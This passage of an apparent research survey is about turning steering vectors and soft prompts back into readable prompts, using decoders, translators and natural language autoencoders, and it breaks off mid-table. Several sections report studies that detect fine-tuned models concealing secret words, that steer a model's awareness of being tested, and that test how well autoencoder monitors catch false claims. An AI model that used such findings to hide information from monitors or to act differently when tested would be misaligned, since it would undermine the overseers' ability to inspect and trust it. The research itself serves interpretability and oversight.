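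A decoder trained on the shifts that instructions cause would still face unfamiliar inputs when given difference-of-means vectors. Akar's German vector comes from activations near the end of finished answers, not from the effect of an instruction. Unfamiliar data doesn't always hurt an inverter. PILS recovered more of the code requests to Llama 2 Chat than of the held-out prompts. But exact recovery in *Language Model Inversion* fell from 27% to between 6% and 11% on prompts from other collections, even though those were still real prompts. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* treats adding noise to an embedding as a defense against inversion, so even small displacements can hurt recovery.

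A decoder's failures would also be hard to spot, because it writes a fluent sentence even when it fails. Someone has to test that sentence on the model, whereas a failed search can be recognized by its high loss.

Another difficulty is that many different vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that adding certain perpendicular components to a steering vector made no detectable difference to behavior, across five traits and two model families. Vectors from entirely different extraction methods also had equivalent effects. A decoder would therefore have to map many inputs to one instruction. One way to teach it this would be to repeat each training pair with the vector perturbed in various ways and the instruction unchanged. This only works if the perturbations don't change the vector's effect, so a sample of them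 would need checking.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a decoder to answer questions about activations. The decoder is a verbalizer, so its descriptions need not work as prompts, unlike the output of an inverse.

### Predicting the prompt behind steered replies

An informal proposal on an online forum uses the steered model's output instead of the vector. A second model would learn to predict the text that came before a given passage, so that it could take a steered reply and produce a prompt that might have caused it. It could be trained on any large text collection, without steering vectors or soft prompts, because the text before each passage would serve as the training target. The model could learn either to fill a gap between a beginning and an ending or to write the chunk that precedes a given one.

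A prediction of this kind favors common prompts, which are not necessarily the ones that match the vector best. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt $s$ given a reply $y$ is

$$P(s \mid y) \propto P(y \mid s)\,P(s).$$

An inverse prompt $s$ only needs to make the steered reply $y$ likely, which means a high $P(y \mid s)$. The factor $P(s)$ rewards prompts that are frequent in the training text. Suppose the steered model answers an English question about baking with a recipe in German. In ordinary text, German recipes follow German questions far more often than they follow English questions that ask for German, so the model doing the inversion would probably return a German question. That question is fluent and would produce a German reply, but it doesn't reveal that the vector changes the language of the answer.

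The gap-filling version can avoid this problem. If the English question is fixed as the beginning and the German reply as the ending, the missing text has to account for the change of language. Using many questions and replies together would help further, because each reply adds its own $P(y \mid s)$ term while $P(s)$ counts only once. Hu and colleagues' text search on a steered model's replies shows that such replies can contain enough information for this, although less reliably than replies produced under a real prompt.

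The proposal also suggests rewarding the predictor when its prompt reproduces the target activations. Gradients cannot pass through the choice of discrete tokens, so training would need reinforcement learning or some other workaround. A predictor trained on one model's activations would work only for that model, and if that model were also the predictor, its activations would change during training. The reward might also push the predictor toward incoherent strings, as in the token searches. The proposal has no published results, so it is unknown how well it would work for steering vectors.

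### Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

Soft prompts share two of the difficulties of steering vectors. They have no source text because gradient descent produces them directly, and they can lie far from the vectors of real words. In both cases, the desired text is also an instruction. However, a soft prompt consists of several vectors at the input, often around 20, whereas a steering vector is usually a single direction in a middle layer.

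The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each of its vectors with the nearest word in the vocabulary. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the resulting words can be trusted. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large and tried to make each one read as an unrelated text. Their loss was

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \frac{\gamma}{L}\,\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2,$$

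where $\ell(p)$ is the ordinary task loss, $t$ is the unrelated text, $E(t)$ is its token embeddings, $L$ is its length, and $\gamma$ was 0.01. The second term keeps the soft prompt near the chosen text while the first improves it at the task. The 62 chosen texts included instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the Pile.

On four of the five tasks, the soft prompt's nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy was at most about 2% below that of an unconstrained soft prompt. On sentiment classification of movie reviews, overlap was 98% and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. Results were weaker on TREC, which classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, with an overlap of 86% and a 2.3% drop in accuracy. High overlap with little loss of accuracy was easier to achieve with larger models and longer prompts. With prompts of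 only four tokens, overlap stayed below 60%.

Khashabi and colleagues assign each vector to the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with it. Multiplying the vector by any positive number doesn't change the assignment, so the vectors assigned to each token form a cone extending from the origin. The model responds differently to different vectors in the same cone. Twenty vectors that can each vary within a cone leave a lot of room to encode a task, which helps explain the result.

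This is a worst-case result, because Khashabi and colleagues started each soft prompt at the unrelated text and penalized it for moving away. It shows that the words nearest to a soft prompt that performs well can be completely misleading, but not that they usually are. Even without this setup, the nearest words can fail as a prompt, as they did when Akar converted the soft suffixes for German into text.

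### Patching a soft prompt into a request for a description

Looking up the word nearest to a single vector ignores how the model processes the whole soft prompt. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) use the model's own processing instead in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. Their method, InSPEcT, involves no training beyond that of the soft prompt.

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record its activations at one layer.
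2. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks with their class labels, such as an emotion task with the labels "joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, replacing the activations at the x's, at some chosen layer, with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If the recorded activations represent a task, the continuation should describe it in the same format as the examples.

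For a soft prompt trained on movie reviews, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every class label of the task and shared most of their words with reference descriptions (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is complete overlap). Ramati and colleagues also tried an empty or nonsensical prompt, to check that the examples in the second prompt weren't supplying the content. The model still produced relevant class labels, though in less consistent formats.

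Descriptions were better for longer soft prompts and for those that performed better. Ramati and colleagues left out TREC because accuracy and interpretability were both low on it.

The descriptions can also reveal properties that nobody intended. The SNLI dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, has well-known shortcuts in which single words give away the correct class. Ramati and colleagues asked for the features that soft prompts trained on SNLI were using. When the resulting description contained one of these words, the model's predictions were biased toward the corresponding class. Otherwise, they were unbiased on average. This kind of result is more useful for steering vectors, since a good description should be able to show that a vector's label is wrong.

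However, InSPEcT's descriptions are not inverses of the soft prompts. Ramati and colleagues state that the descriptions do not replace the soft prompt and may not make the model output the class labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues, who used InSPEcT as a baseline for their own translator, found that it also depends heavily on which layers the activations are taken from and inserted into.

### A translator trained on many soft prompts

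Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, train a model to read soft prompts and write the corresponding instructions. Each training pair requires a task with its own dataset, a soft prompt trained on that task, and a text description of the task. They made two collections of tasks.

- The classification collection has 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels, such as "music, films, books, art, software". A language model wrote 100 sentences for every label. The target text is simply the list of labels.
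- The general collection has 539 training tasks and 96 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of varied language tasks. The target text is the task's written instruction.

They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for every task on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The translator began as a copy of the same model. They fine-tuned it to output the target text when given the 20 vectors, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They trained a separate translator for each collection.

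The table compares the translators with InSPEcT on test tasks.

| Test tasks | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Share of true labels named | 0.80 | 0 |
| Classification | F1, which also penalizes wrong labels | 0.68 | 0 |
| General | Word overlap with the true instruction (ROUGE-L) | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| General | Similarity in meaning to the true instruction (cosine) | 0.427 | 0.269 |
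| General | Task score as a prompt, relative to the soft prompt | 32% | 13% |

InSPEcT is not as weak as its scores of zero suggest. Kongsomjit and colleagues chose one pair of layers for the whole classification collection, using only 50 of its datasets, because a full search would have taken about 95 days. On the five standard tasks from Ramati and colleagues' study, InSPEcT named every label on three and the translator on four.

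The last row of the table matters most for inversion because it measures whether the text works as a prompt. The soft prompts scored 0.7 on average, measured by the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. A single text from the translator scored 0.18. Kongsomjit and colleagues raised this to 0.22 by sampling ten texts for each soft prompt and keeping the one that did best on the task's training examples. Further training on pairs of better and worse texts from the translator reached 0.23 at most, although such feedback could have helped if the texts had been close to a good prompt.

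The true instructions scored only about 0.24 in a check on the general collection, so even a perfect translator that always wrote the official instruction would retain about a third of the soft prompts' performance. The 32% therefore looks less like a failure of translation. The other two thirds comes from something the instructions don't contain. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt also encodes how to solve the task, while their training texts only describe the task. Answer format may also explain part of the gap. Training a soft prompt on 450 examples can make the model give only the answer, and extra words can lower a correct answer's overlap score.

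The 32% figure also isn't corrected for what the model can do without knowing the task. About 84% of the translator's texts scored at least as well as a generic prompt asking for the "best prediction of the output", compared with 47% of InSPEcT's. So most of the texts carried some task information, but about one in six did worse than the generic prompt, which had none. The texts worked at least as well on GPT-4o mini, a model from another company. Text that reads as an ordinary request has an advantage here, since Akar's raw suffixes often lost their effect on other models.

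Given an unfamiliar input, a decoder can return a wrong instruction that a reader would have no reason to doubt from the text alone. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried the general translator on seven classification datasets from outside its collection, and it identified the classes in six. For the seventh, SST-5, the task is to rate the sentiment of movie reviews on a five-point scale, but the translator returned an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information.

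The choice of training tasks also mattered. In an earlier version of the classification collection, a dataset's five labels didn't have to be related. The translator trained on that version named 33% of TREC's labels, compared with 83% for the one trained on the final version. Neither was trained on TREC. A decoder for steering vectors would presumably also need training examples that resemble the vectors people use, with close contrasts such as curt and polite replies.

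Soft prompts that performed poorly could still be translated well, contrary to what Ramati and colleagues had found. One soft prompt got 41% of its test cases right, yet the translator still named all five of its labels: pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt may encode the right task while the model fails to carry it out. If the same held for steering, a decoder could name the intended behavior of a vector that barely works, so its text would not reliably indicate the vector's actual effect.

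A translator works only for the model whose soft prompts it was trained on, and training one took about three days on a single A100 GPU. For text embeddings, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids some of this per-model training with a corrector that takes only draft texts as input, not the embedding. The corrector can therefore be trained on drafts from one encoder and repair drafts from another.

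The training labels limit the translator more than its resource demands do. Kongsomjit and colleagues assume that a task's soft prompt encodes its written description, because no one knows the true text. The same shortcut for steering would pair each vector with the name of its contrast dataset, such as "sycophancy". The decoder would then learn to predict what the vector's makers meant it to do, which they already know. Training on pairs of instructions and the measured shifts they caused avoids this problem, but the training data would then contain no difference-of-means vectors, so the decoder would first be given one at test time.

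## Models that describe an activation in words

The soft-prompt translators learned from task descriptions written by people, but most steering vectors have no such descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem because it trains without labels. It learns to turn an activation into a description, then turn that description back into an activation similar to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

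### How reconstruction trains a description

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation as input, in the place where one token's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs an activation. Training scales both the original activation $h$ and the reconstructor's output $R(z)$ to length 1, so the squared distance between them depends only on their cosine. The basic reward for a description $z$ is

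$$r = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 = -2\bigl(1-\cos(h, R(z))\bigr).$$

The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles to the original, and −4 for one that points the opposite way. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives −0.2. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer on this reward, and ordinary regression trains the reconstructor on the same descriptions.

Because of the scaling, a steering vector and its double become the same input to the verbalizer, so a description of the vector alone can't convey the steering strength. That strength made a large difference in Akar's searches.

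The reward doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved, much as token searches produce gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both models on ordinary prose. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. Then, during reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style.

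NLAs are scored by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The first stage of training reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score drops only slightly when another model paraphrases the descriptions, shuffles their points or translates them into French, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text rather than a private code. Summarizing a description in two or three sentences lowers the score much more, so condensing one into a short prompt may also lose much of the information.

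The descriptions also contain many false statements, and the rate of these stays roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more often right than specific details, and statements that recur at several neighboring tokens are more often right than those that don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means.

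One of their cases resembles the German steering vector. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt entirely in English. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts translated into English were paired with replies in the original language. A description can thus point to a cause nobody had proposed, which a label taken from a contrast dataset can't do.

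### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they know, usually because an instruction in the conversation determines them. LatentQA, the decoder from Pan and colleagues, is an early example.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the LatentQA data to turn NLA verbalizers into oracles, which did better than an oracle trained directly from the original model. However, first training the model to reproduce the tokens that preceded an activation took less compute and was often as good. Rewording a question could move an oracle's score by 10% in either direction, and the oracles confidently gave made-up answers.

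Asking an oracle whether a steering vector makes replies sycophantic also suggests the answer, and the oracle can answer yes because that is plausible. An NLA gets no such hint, so if its description of a vector mentions flattery, that is somewhat stronger evidence. But a researcher can ask an oracle about the one property they care about, while an NLA's few paragraphs may cover something else.

### The reconstructor is not the original model

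Suppose an NLA reads an activation steered by the German vector and writes, "An English question about baking, with a German answer about to begin." If the reconstructor returns almost exactly the steered activation, the description has succeeded by the NLA's measure. But an inverse has to work as part of a prompt to the original model. Given this sentence, the model might answer in German, or it might comment on the sentence and carry on in English, and the reconstruction score doesn't show which it would do.

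Both the reconstructor and the original model turn text into activations, but they do so differently.

| | Reconstructor | Original model reading a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy changed by training, cut off at the layer of interest | Unchanged, all layers |
| Where the text goes | Inside a fixed request for a summary | In the user's message or a system message |
| Where the activation is read | Last token of that request | The steered positions, such as the template tokens |
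| Last step | A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) | None |
| What it should match | A whole activation, scaled to length 1 | The scaled steering vector, as a shift from the activation without the text |

The reconstructor starts as a copy of the original model, so the two may still process text somewhat alike. But training favors any change that improves its reconstructions, whether or not the original model processes text that way. The affine map can also move every output to a different region of activation space.

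The reconstructor can nevertheless turn words into working steering vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the line break suggested that the model was going to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs at the line break made the model end the next line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description gave a vector that led to odd numbers more often than a random vector did.

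In these experiments, the original model receives a vector that the reconstructor made from the description, not the description itself. The results therefore show that the words carry causally relevant information, but not that they would work as a prompt. The rabbit vector would be a good test of whether they do, because its intended effect is already in words. The natural prompt to try is "End the second line with 'mouse'."

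### Feeding the description to the original model

Testing whether a description works as an inverse also requires running the original model on the description and comparing the resulting activations with the steered ones.

1. Sample several descriptions of the steering vector, or of activations steered by it.
2. Have a language model that sees only these descriptions rewrite them as an instruction, and keep the unedited descriptions as further candidates.
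3. Add each candidate to a set of ordinary questions, run the original model without steering, and measure the average induced shift at the steering layer and positions.
4. Compare this shift with the scaled steering vector. Adding no text gives one reference point, and paraphrases of a plain request give another.
5. Compare the replies with the steered model's replies.

In the second step, the rewriter must not know the vector's label, because it could then write a successful instruction from the label alone. The same uncertainty affects Akar's rewritten suffixes.

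No published study seems to have tried this procedure on an NLA's descriptions. Testing a few hundred steering vectors this way would show whether a high reconstruction score predicts a good prompt. If it does, the reconstructor is a convenient substitute, because it needs one partial run per description instead of a run for each question. If it doesn't, the induced shift could replace the reconstructor's output in the reward. The verbalizer would then learn to write prompts instead of descriptions, but each training step would take more compute.

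The closest published work, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), tests short concepts. It starts from J-lens, which ranks single tokens by how strongly an activation favors them in later layers. For an activation that represents a black hole, J-lens may give only "black". The paper's method, Concept Lens, has the model complete such fragments into candidate phrases. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember a concept and continues with an unrelated fact about Paris. The method reads the activations at the tokens of that fact, subtracts the usual activation at each position and averages the differences. The result is essentially the shift that the phrase causes in the original model, obtained without a trained reconstructor. Concept Lens ranks the candidates by how closely their shifts match the direction of the activation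 being read.

Gong and colleagues split each of 500 words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and looked for the known direction closest to the shift. That direction belonged to the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases across five models, compared with at most 66.8% for methods that used the pieces separately. They then tried 2,400 fill-in-the-blank sentences that required an unstated intermediate concept. When the correct phrase was among the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of the sentences, depending on the model and lens. When the method also had to find the phrase, this fell to 23.1% to 61.9%. Replacing one concept's representation with another's also moved the model's answers toward those that fit the new concept.

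These results suggest that scoring text by the original model's activations is workable and that finding good candidates is harder. An NLA could supply candidates. But the targets in this study were activations from ordinary text, the candidates were short phrases, and the comparison used only direction. A prompt meant to reproduce a steering vector must also match its strength, at least roughly. An instruction such as "answer in German" may also not leave the same kind of trace as a noun the model has been told to remember.

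### Descriptions of activation differences

A steering vector isn't an activation from any text, so a verbalizer trained on ordinary activations might fail on it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

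The first test used word analogies. Adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give something close to "queen". The test included 30,176 such vectors, built from a standard collection of analogies, with four sampled descriptions of each. At the position of the word, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target word, depending on the model. Almost none named the subtracted word, while 27% to 34% named one of the added words and 45% to 78% named the other. The verbalizer thus responds to the sign of each term, which matters for steering vectors because they consist of one set of activations minus another.

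Two checks count against the possibility that the verbalizer read "woman" and produced "queen" by association. Among descriptions that named neither added word, the share naming the target was even higher, at 91% to 95%. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found that when the activation in the role of "woman" never evoked the target by itself, the composed vector still led to the target in 77% to 82% of descriptions.

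The analogy vectors are probably easier to describe than steering vectors because they keep the component that all of a model's activations share. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves a total weight of one, which preserves that component, while a difference-of-means vector has a total weight of zero and loses it. In this respect, an analogy vector is more like a steered activation than like a bare steering vector.

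The descriptions also depended on token position. At the assistant's role name in the chat template, they named none of the four words in any model. At the last line break before the reply, they named the target reliably only in the largest model. Akar's German vector comes from a template token, so a verbalizer may reveal little about such a vector even if the vector steers well.

In the second test, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the verbalizer true activation differences. For each of the four models, they used 20 fine-tuned versions that each conceal a secret word. They ran the original model and a fine-tuned version on the same neutral prompts and subtracted the activations. For most versions, the descriptions revealed the secret word at some position. The best positions came before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on the prompt. Within the message, an inspector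 reading four descriptions found the word less than 30% of the time for most versions. The words "book" and "song" turned up for nearly every version, so finding them was not evidence of a secret. Descriptions of different steering vectors would also need to be compared, to identify words that appear regardless of the vector.

Differences between activations lie outside the verbalizer's training data, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two of the NLAs further. They kept the reconstruction reward and added a bonus when the description contained the right word. The training vectors came from six of the secret-keeping versions and a larger number of analogies. On seven versions left out of training, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen verbalizer's descriptions still included the other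 versions' secrets less than 2% of the time in most cases, so it hadn't just learned to list more nouns. The same training could use the pairs of instructions and measured shifts suggested earlier for a decoder, with the instruction replacing the secret word.

Positions that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal that the model was concealing something, and vice versa. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the descriptions are so short that one strong concept can crowd out another. If so, the description of a vector that makes replies both German and curt might mention only the German.

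Broader changes in behavior were harder to identify. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had each been fine-tuned to give bad advice in one area (finance, medicine or extreme sports). An automated judge tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from each method's output and received a grade from 1 to 5 for how well it succeeded.

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines several readouts of the difference | 3.55 |
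| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| No internal access, but up to five questions to each model | 1.80 |

The NLA descriptions typically opened with a label for genre and format and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The judge mistook the repeated labels for the main finding. Activation Difference Lens, the best method on average, includes text that the model writes while the activation difference steers it. So the steered model's output may be a better source for a readable prompt than a description of the vector, at least for behaviors that can't be summed up in one word.

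### Descriptions of steered activations

The alternative is to add the vector to an activation first and have the verbalizer describe the result, which is closer to what it saw in training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built steering vectors for 57 concepts in Qwen3-8B, each from 64 pairs of passages. They left out a 58th vector, for xylophones, because it didn't make the model talk about them. They added each vector at layer 12 while the model read 48 web documents, then had an NLA describe the resulting activations at layer 24. A language model judged whether each description was noticeably about the concept.

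Bazzani and Mossing plot the success rates but don't state the numbers. The rate improved for most of the NLA's training, although scores on some of their other tests peaked early and then declined. Activations from layers 12 and 18 revealed the concept more reliably than those from layer 24, even though the NLA was trained only on layer 24. An NLA that received activations from 28 layers at once was also more sensitive to steering, as expected when the steering occurs at one of the added layers.

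A final round of training against false statements made the descriptions more accurate about the text but less sensitive to steering. This may be because the judge in that round rewarded claims that fit the document, and a steered concept usually has nothing to do with the document. A verbalizer that learns to report only what the document supports may stop reporting a steering vector's effect.

The steering in this test was strong, because each vector was as long as the median activation. In a simplified calculation where the vector is at right angles to an activation of the same length, the steered and original activations have a cosine of about 0.71. If the description left out the steering and the reconstructor recovered the original perfectly, the reward would be −0.59. If the vector were only a tenth as long, the cosine would be 0.995, as in the earlier example, and the reward would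 be −0.01. That loss is small for an NLA that still leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so descriptions may omit a gentle steering vector even if it changes the reply.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to describe steered activations, with a vector for an abstract condition instead of a topic. They subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply, generated a description of the activation at each token, and counted the reply as showing awareness of testing if any of the 50 descriptions did. On all six test sets, steering toward the condition raised this measure and steering away lowered it, including on sets where the replies never mentioned a test. NLA descriptions can therefore reflect a steering vector whose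 effect isn't visible in the output. The researchers consider the measure useful for comparisons, but not as an estimate of the model's actual belief.

In both studies the researchers knew what each vector was for, and the judge only had to recognize it in the description. Turning a vector back into a readable prompt is harder, because the reader has to separate the vector's effect from everything else in the description without being told what to look for. Comparing descriptions of the same token with and without steering would make this easier.

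### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that scoring descriptions by reconstruction rewards the wrong property. A description has to contain enough information to pick out the activation, but it doesn't have to be right about what the activation does. In their example, a state that occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" is described as the model's decision to soften bad news. Listing those words may be enough to identify the state. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged, and a false account of the state's purpose would lower the score only if its wording changed the reconstruction.

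Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to the edited descriptions. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moves the reconstruction to a different region, which shows that the word designates a state, but not that the state plays the role the description assigns to it. They prefer intervention tests, in which researchers change the state and check whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

Their argument is conceptual, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide relevant data. Deleting a true statement from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the score partly reflects truth. However, the difference was noisy, and deleting a false statement hurt more if it was related to the text. All of these statements were about the input text, and nobody has run the same check on claims about what the model is doing.

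*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one released NLA by treating the verbalizer's own description of an activation as the true account and comparing it with alternatives. The reconstructor turned each account back into an activation, and the account whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation won. The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against fluent copies with a single false claim. The sample size for the 60.2% figure was 35 and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. A rewrite that kept the meaning changed the reconstruction very little, so a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor doesn't explain the result.

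The false claims were about the content of the conversation. Denamganaï considers such claims the easiest to test, and considers the reconstructor a generous test because it compares each account with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. Still, an imperfect reconstructor may not detect the small shift caused by changing one claim, and a person might sometimes spot the error from its meaning.

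For steering, a difference of a single claim between two descriptions matters. "The reply will be in German" and "the reply will be in Dutch" might reconstruct an activation about equally well, but running both as instructions would show which is right, because the replies would be in different languages. This test is the kind of intervention that Šekrst and Geld ask for. But "Answer in German" and "The user's native language is German" could both produce German replies, so success as a prompt wouldn't show which better describes how the vector works.

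### Vectors optimized to get a chosen answer

An activation oracle is normally asked what a given vector represents. An informal project described in *Dreaming Vectors* instead searched for a vector that would make the oracle give a chosen answer. The oracle was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The search started from noise and used gradient descent to raise the probability of the answer until it exceeded about 99%. For example, the chosen answer could be "bird" when the question was which animals the model was thinking of. The project then scaled the vector up and added it to the original model at layer 21.

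Some of these vectors did steer the model. When asked to name five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the bird vector, it listed five birds. A vector optimized for "sycophantic" worked in perhaps 30% of attempts, and the author's rough guess is that most examples showed an effect about 40% of the time. The vector for a male user had the intended effect only at a negative strength. In one run, the search for a male-user vector found one that also made the model answer in Dutch. The chosen word was at best a partial description of that vector, since the oracle's question covered gender but not the language of the reply.

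In a variation, the search added a penalty for changing the original model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. This search found another vector for which the oracle's answer was "bird" with the same confidence. Adding it at the same strength changed the final layer far less, with a mean squared error of about 1.5 compared with 52 for the first vector. The model still listed dogs, cats and elephants. At more than three times the strength, its output became incoherent but still didn't mention birds. The result held in three attempts. For the other concepts, the penalty removed the steering effect less reliably.

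The second bird vector does not change the model's behavior at any strength that leaves the model coherent, so the correct inverse, judged by behavior, is no added text. The oracle answers "bird", but a prompt asking for birds would change the model's behavior. Comparing the prompt's effect with the vector's would reveal this mistake, which the answer alone does not show.

The example is a worst case, like the soft prompts trained to sit near unrelated words, because the project deliberately searched for a misleading vector. It doesn't show how often an oracle is wrong about ordinary steering vectors. When the project built contrastive vectors for the same concepts, the oracle recognized those too, although nearly all had a cosine below 0.05 with the optimized ones. The project took about 20 hours and used a single model and layer, and the author judged most of the steering by reading a few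 replies. A more systematic version could start with difference-of-means vectors already tested on behavior, and count how often the oracle names the intended concept for those that steered and those that didn't.

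## Which steering vectors have a readable counterpart

The way someone made a steering vector often suggests a text to try before running any search or decoder. If the vector came from comparing a model's activations with and without the sentence "Answer in German", that sentence is a candidate inverse, but a vector made by subtracting one model's activations from another's may have no such candidate.

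| How the vector is made | Text it suggests | Evidence on that text |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of prompts or system instructions | The instruction | Usually produces the behavior, often more strongly than a simple vector does |
| Labeled examples of a concept | The concept's name, phrased as a request | Works for concepts such as politeness |
| Gradient training | An instruction, if one produced the training replies | Close activations when it did, otherwise little |
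| Unsupervised search | None, until someone writes a label | A prompt from the label beats the vector at producing the labeled concept |
| Fine-tuned model minus original model | None | Verbalizers can name a hidden word, but no one has tested their descriptions as prompts |

### What each method supplies

Some vectors come directly from an instruction. Zhu and Zhu made one for the format of a final answer by running 50 math problems with and without a formatting instruction, then taking the difference between the average activations at the last prompt token. Before rescaling, this vector is the average shift the instruction causes at that token. If the shift varies little between problems, the instruction's shift on any single problem is close to the vector. Rescaling can remove this match. Zhu and Zhu tried lengths from 0.01 to 10 times that of a typical activation and kept the one that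 worked best, which may differ from the length of the instruction's own shift.

Other contrasts use opposite instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte tested traits such as sycophancy with a pipeline by Chen and colleagues (2025), which generates five instructions to show a trait and five to show its opposite. For sycophancy, the resulting vector represents the whole change from blunt to flattering. An instruction to flatter produces only part of that change, because the model starts from its ordinary behavior.

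Labeled examples contain no instruction, but their labels usually suggest one. Zhu and Zhu build a sentiment vector from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and compare it with the prompt "Respond with clearly positive sentiment." The two aren't obviously equivalent, because the vector captures what changes when the model reads positive text, while the prompt is an instruction to write it. Akar's German vector also comes from labeled examples.

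Whether a vector trained by gradient descent has a readable counterpart depends more on the training target than on the algorithm. Heyman and Vandeputte train vectors on replies that the model wrote under a known instruction, so that instruction is a candidate text for the vector. A vector trained with reinforcement learning comes with a reward but no such text. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimize a vector from a single example, and the example's subject can be a poor guide to what the vector does. One of their vectors, aimed at a narrow programming behavior, also changed answers to unrelated questions.

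A steering vector can be made by subtracting a model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) run both models on identical prompts, subtract the activations token by token, and average the differences within each prompt and then across prompts. Because both models read the same text, there is no difference in wording that could serve as a label for the vector. Labeling it by the fine-tuning data can also mislead. The study's main vector came from a model fine-tuned on one kind of programming task, but it changed the model's behavior on subjects unrelated to programming.

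An unsupervised search, such as training a sparse autoencoder, produces directions without labels. A person or a language model typically labels each direction afterward by looking at texts that activate it. Adding the direction may have a different effect than those texts suggest, so the label is a hypothesis about the effect.

### How readable prompts compare on behavior

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, provides the broadest comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte use two subsets of it, each with 500 concepts taken from a random sample of sparse-autoencoder latents in layer 20 of a Gemma-2 model. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one lowers it sharply. The table combines published scores with those from Heyman and Vandeputte's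 own methods.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
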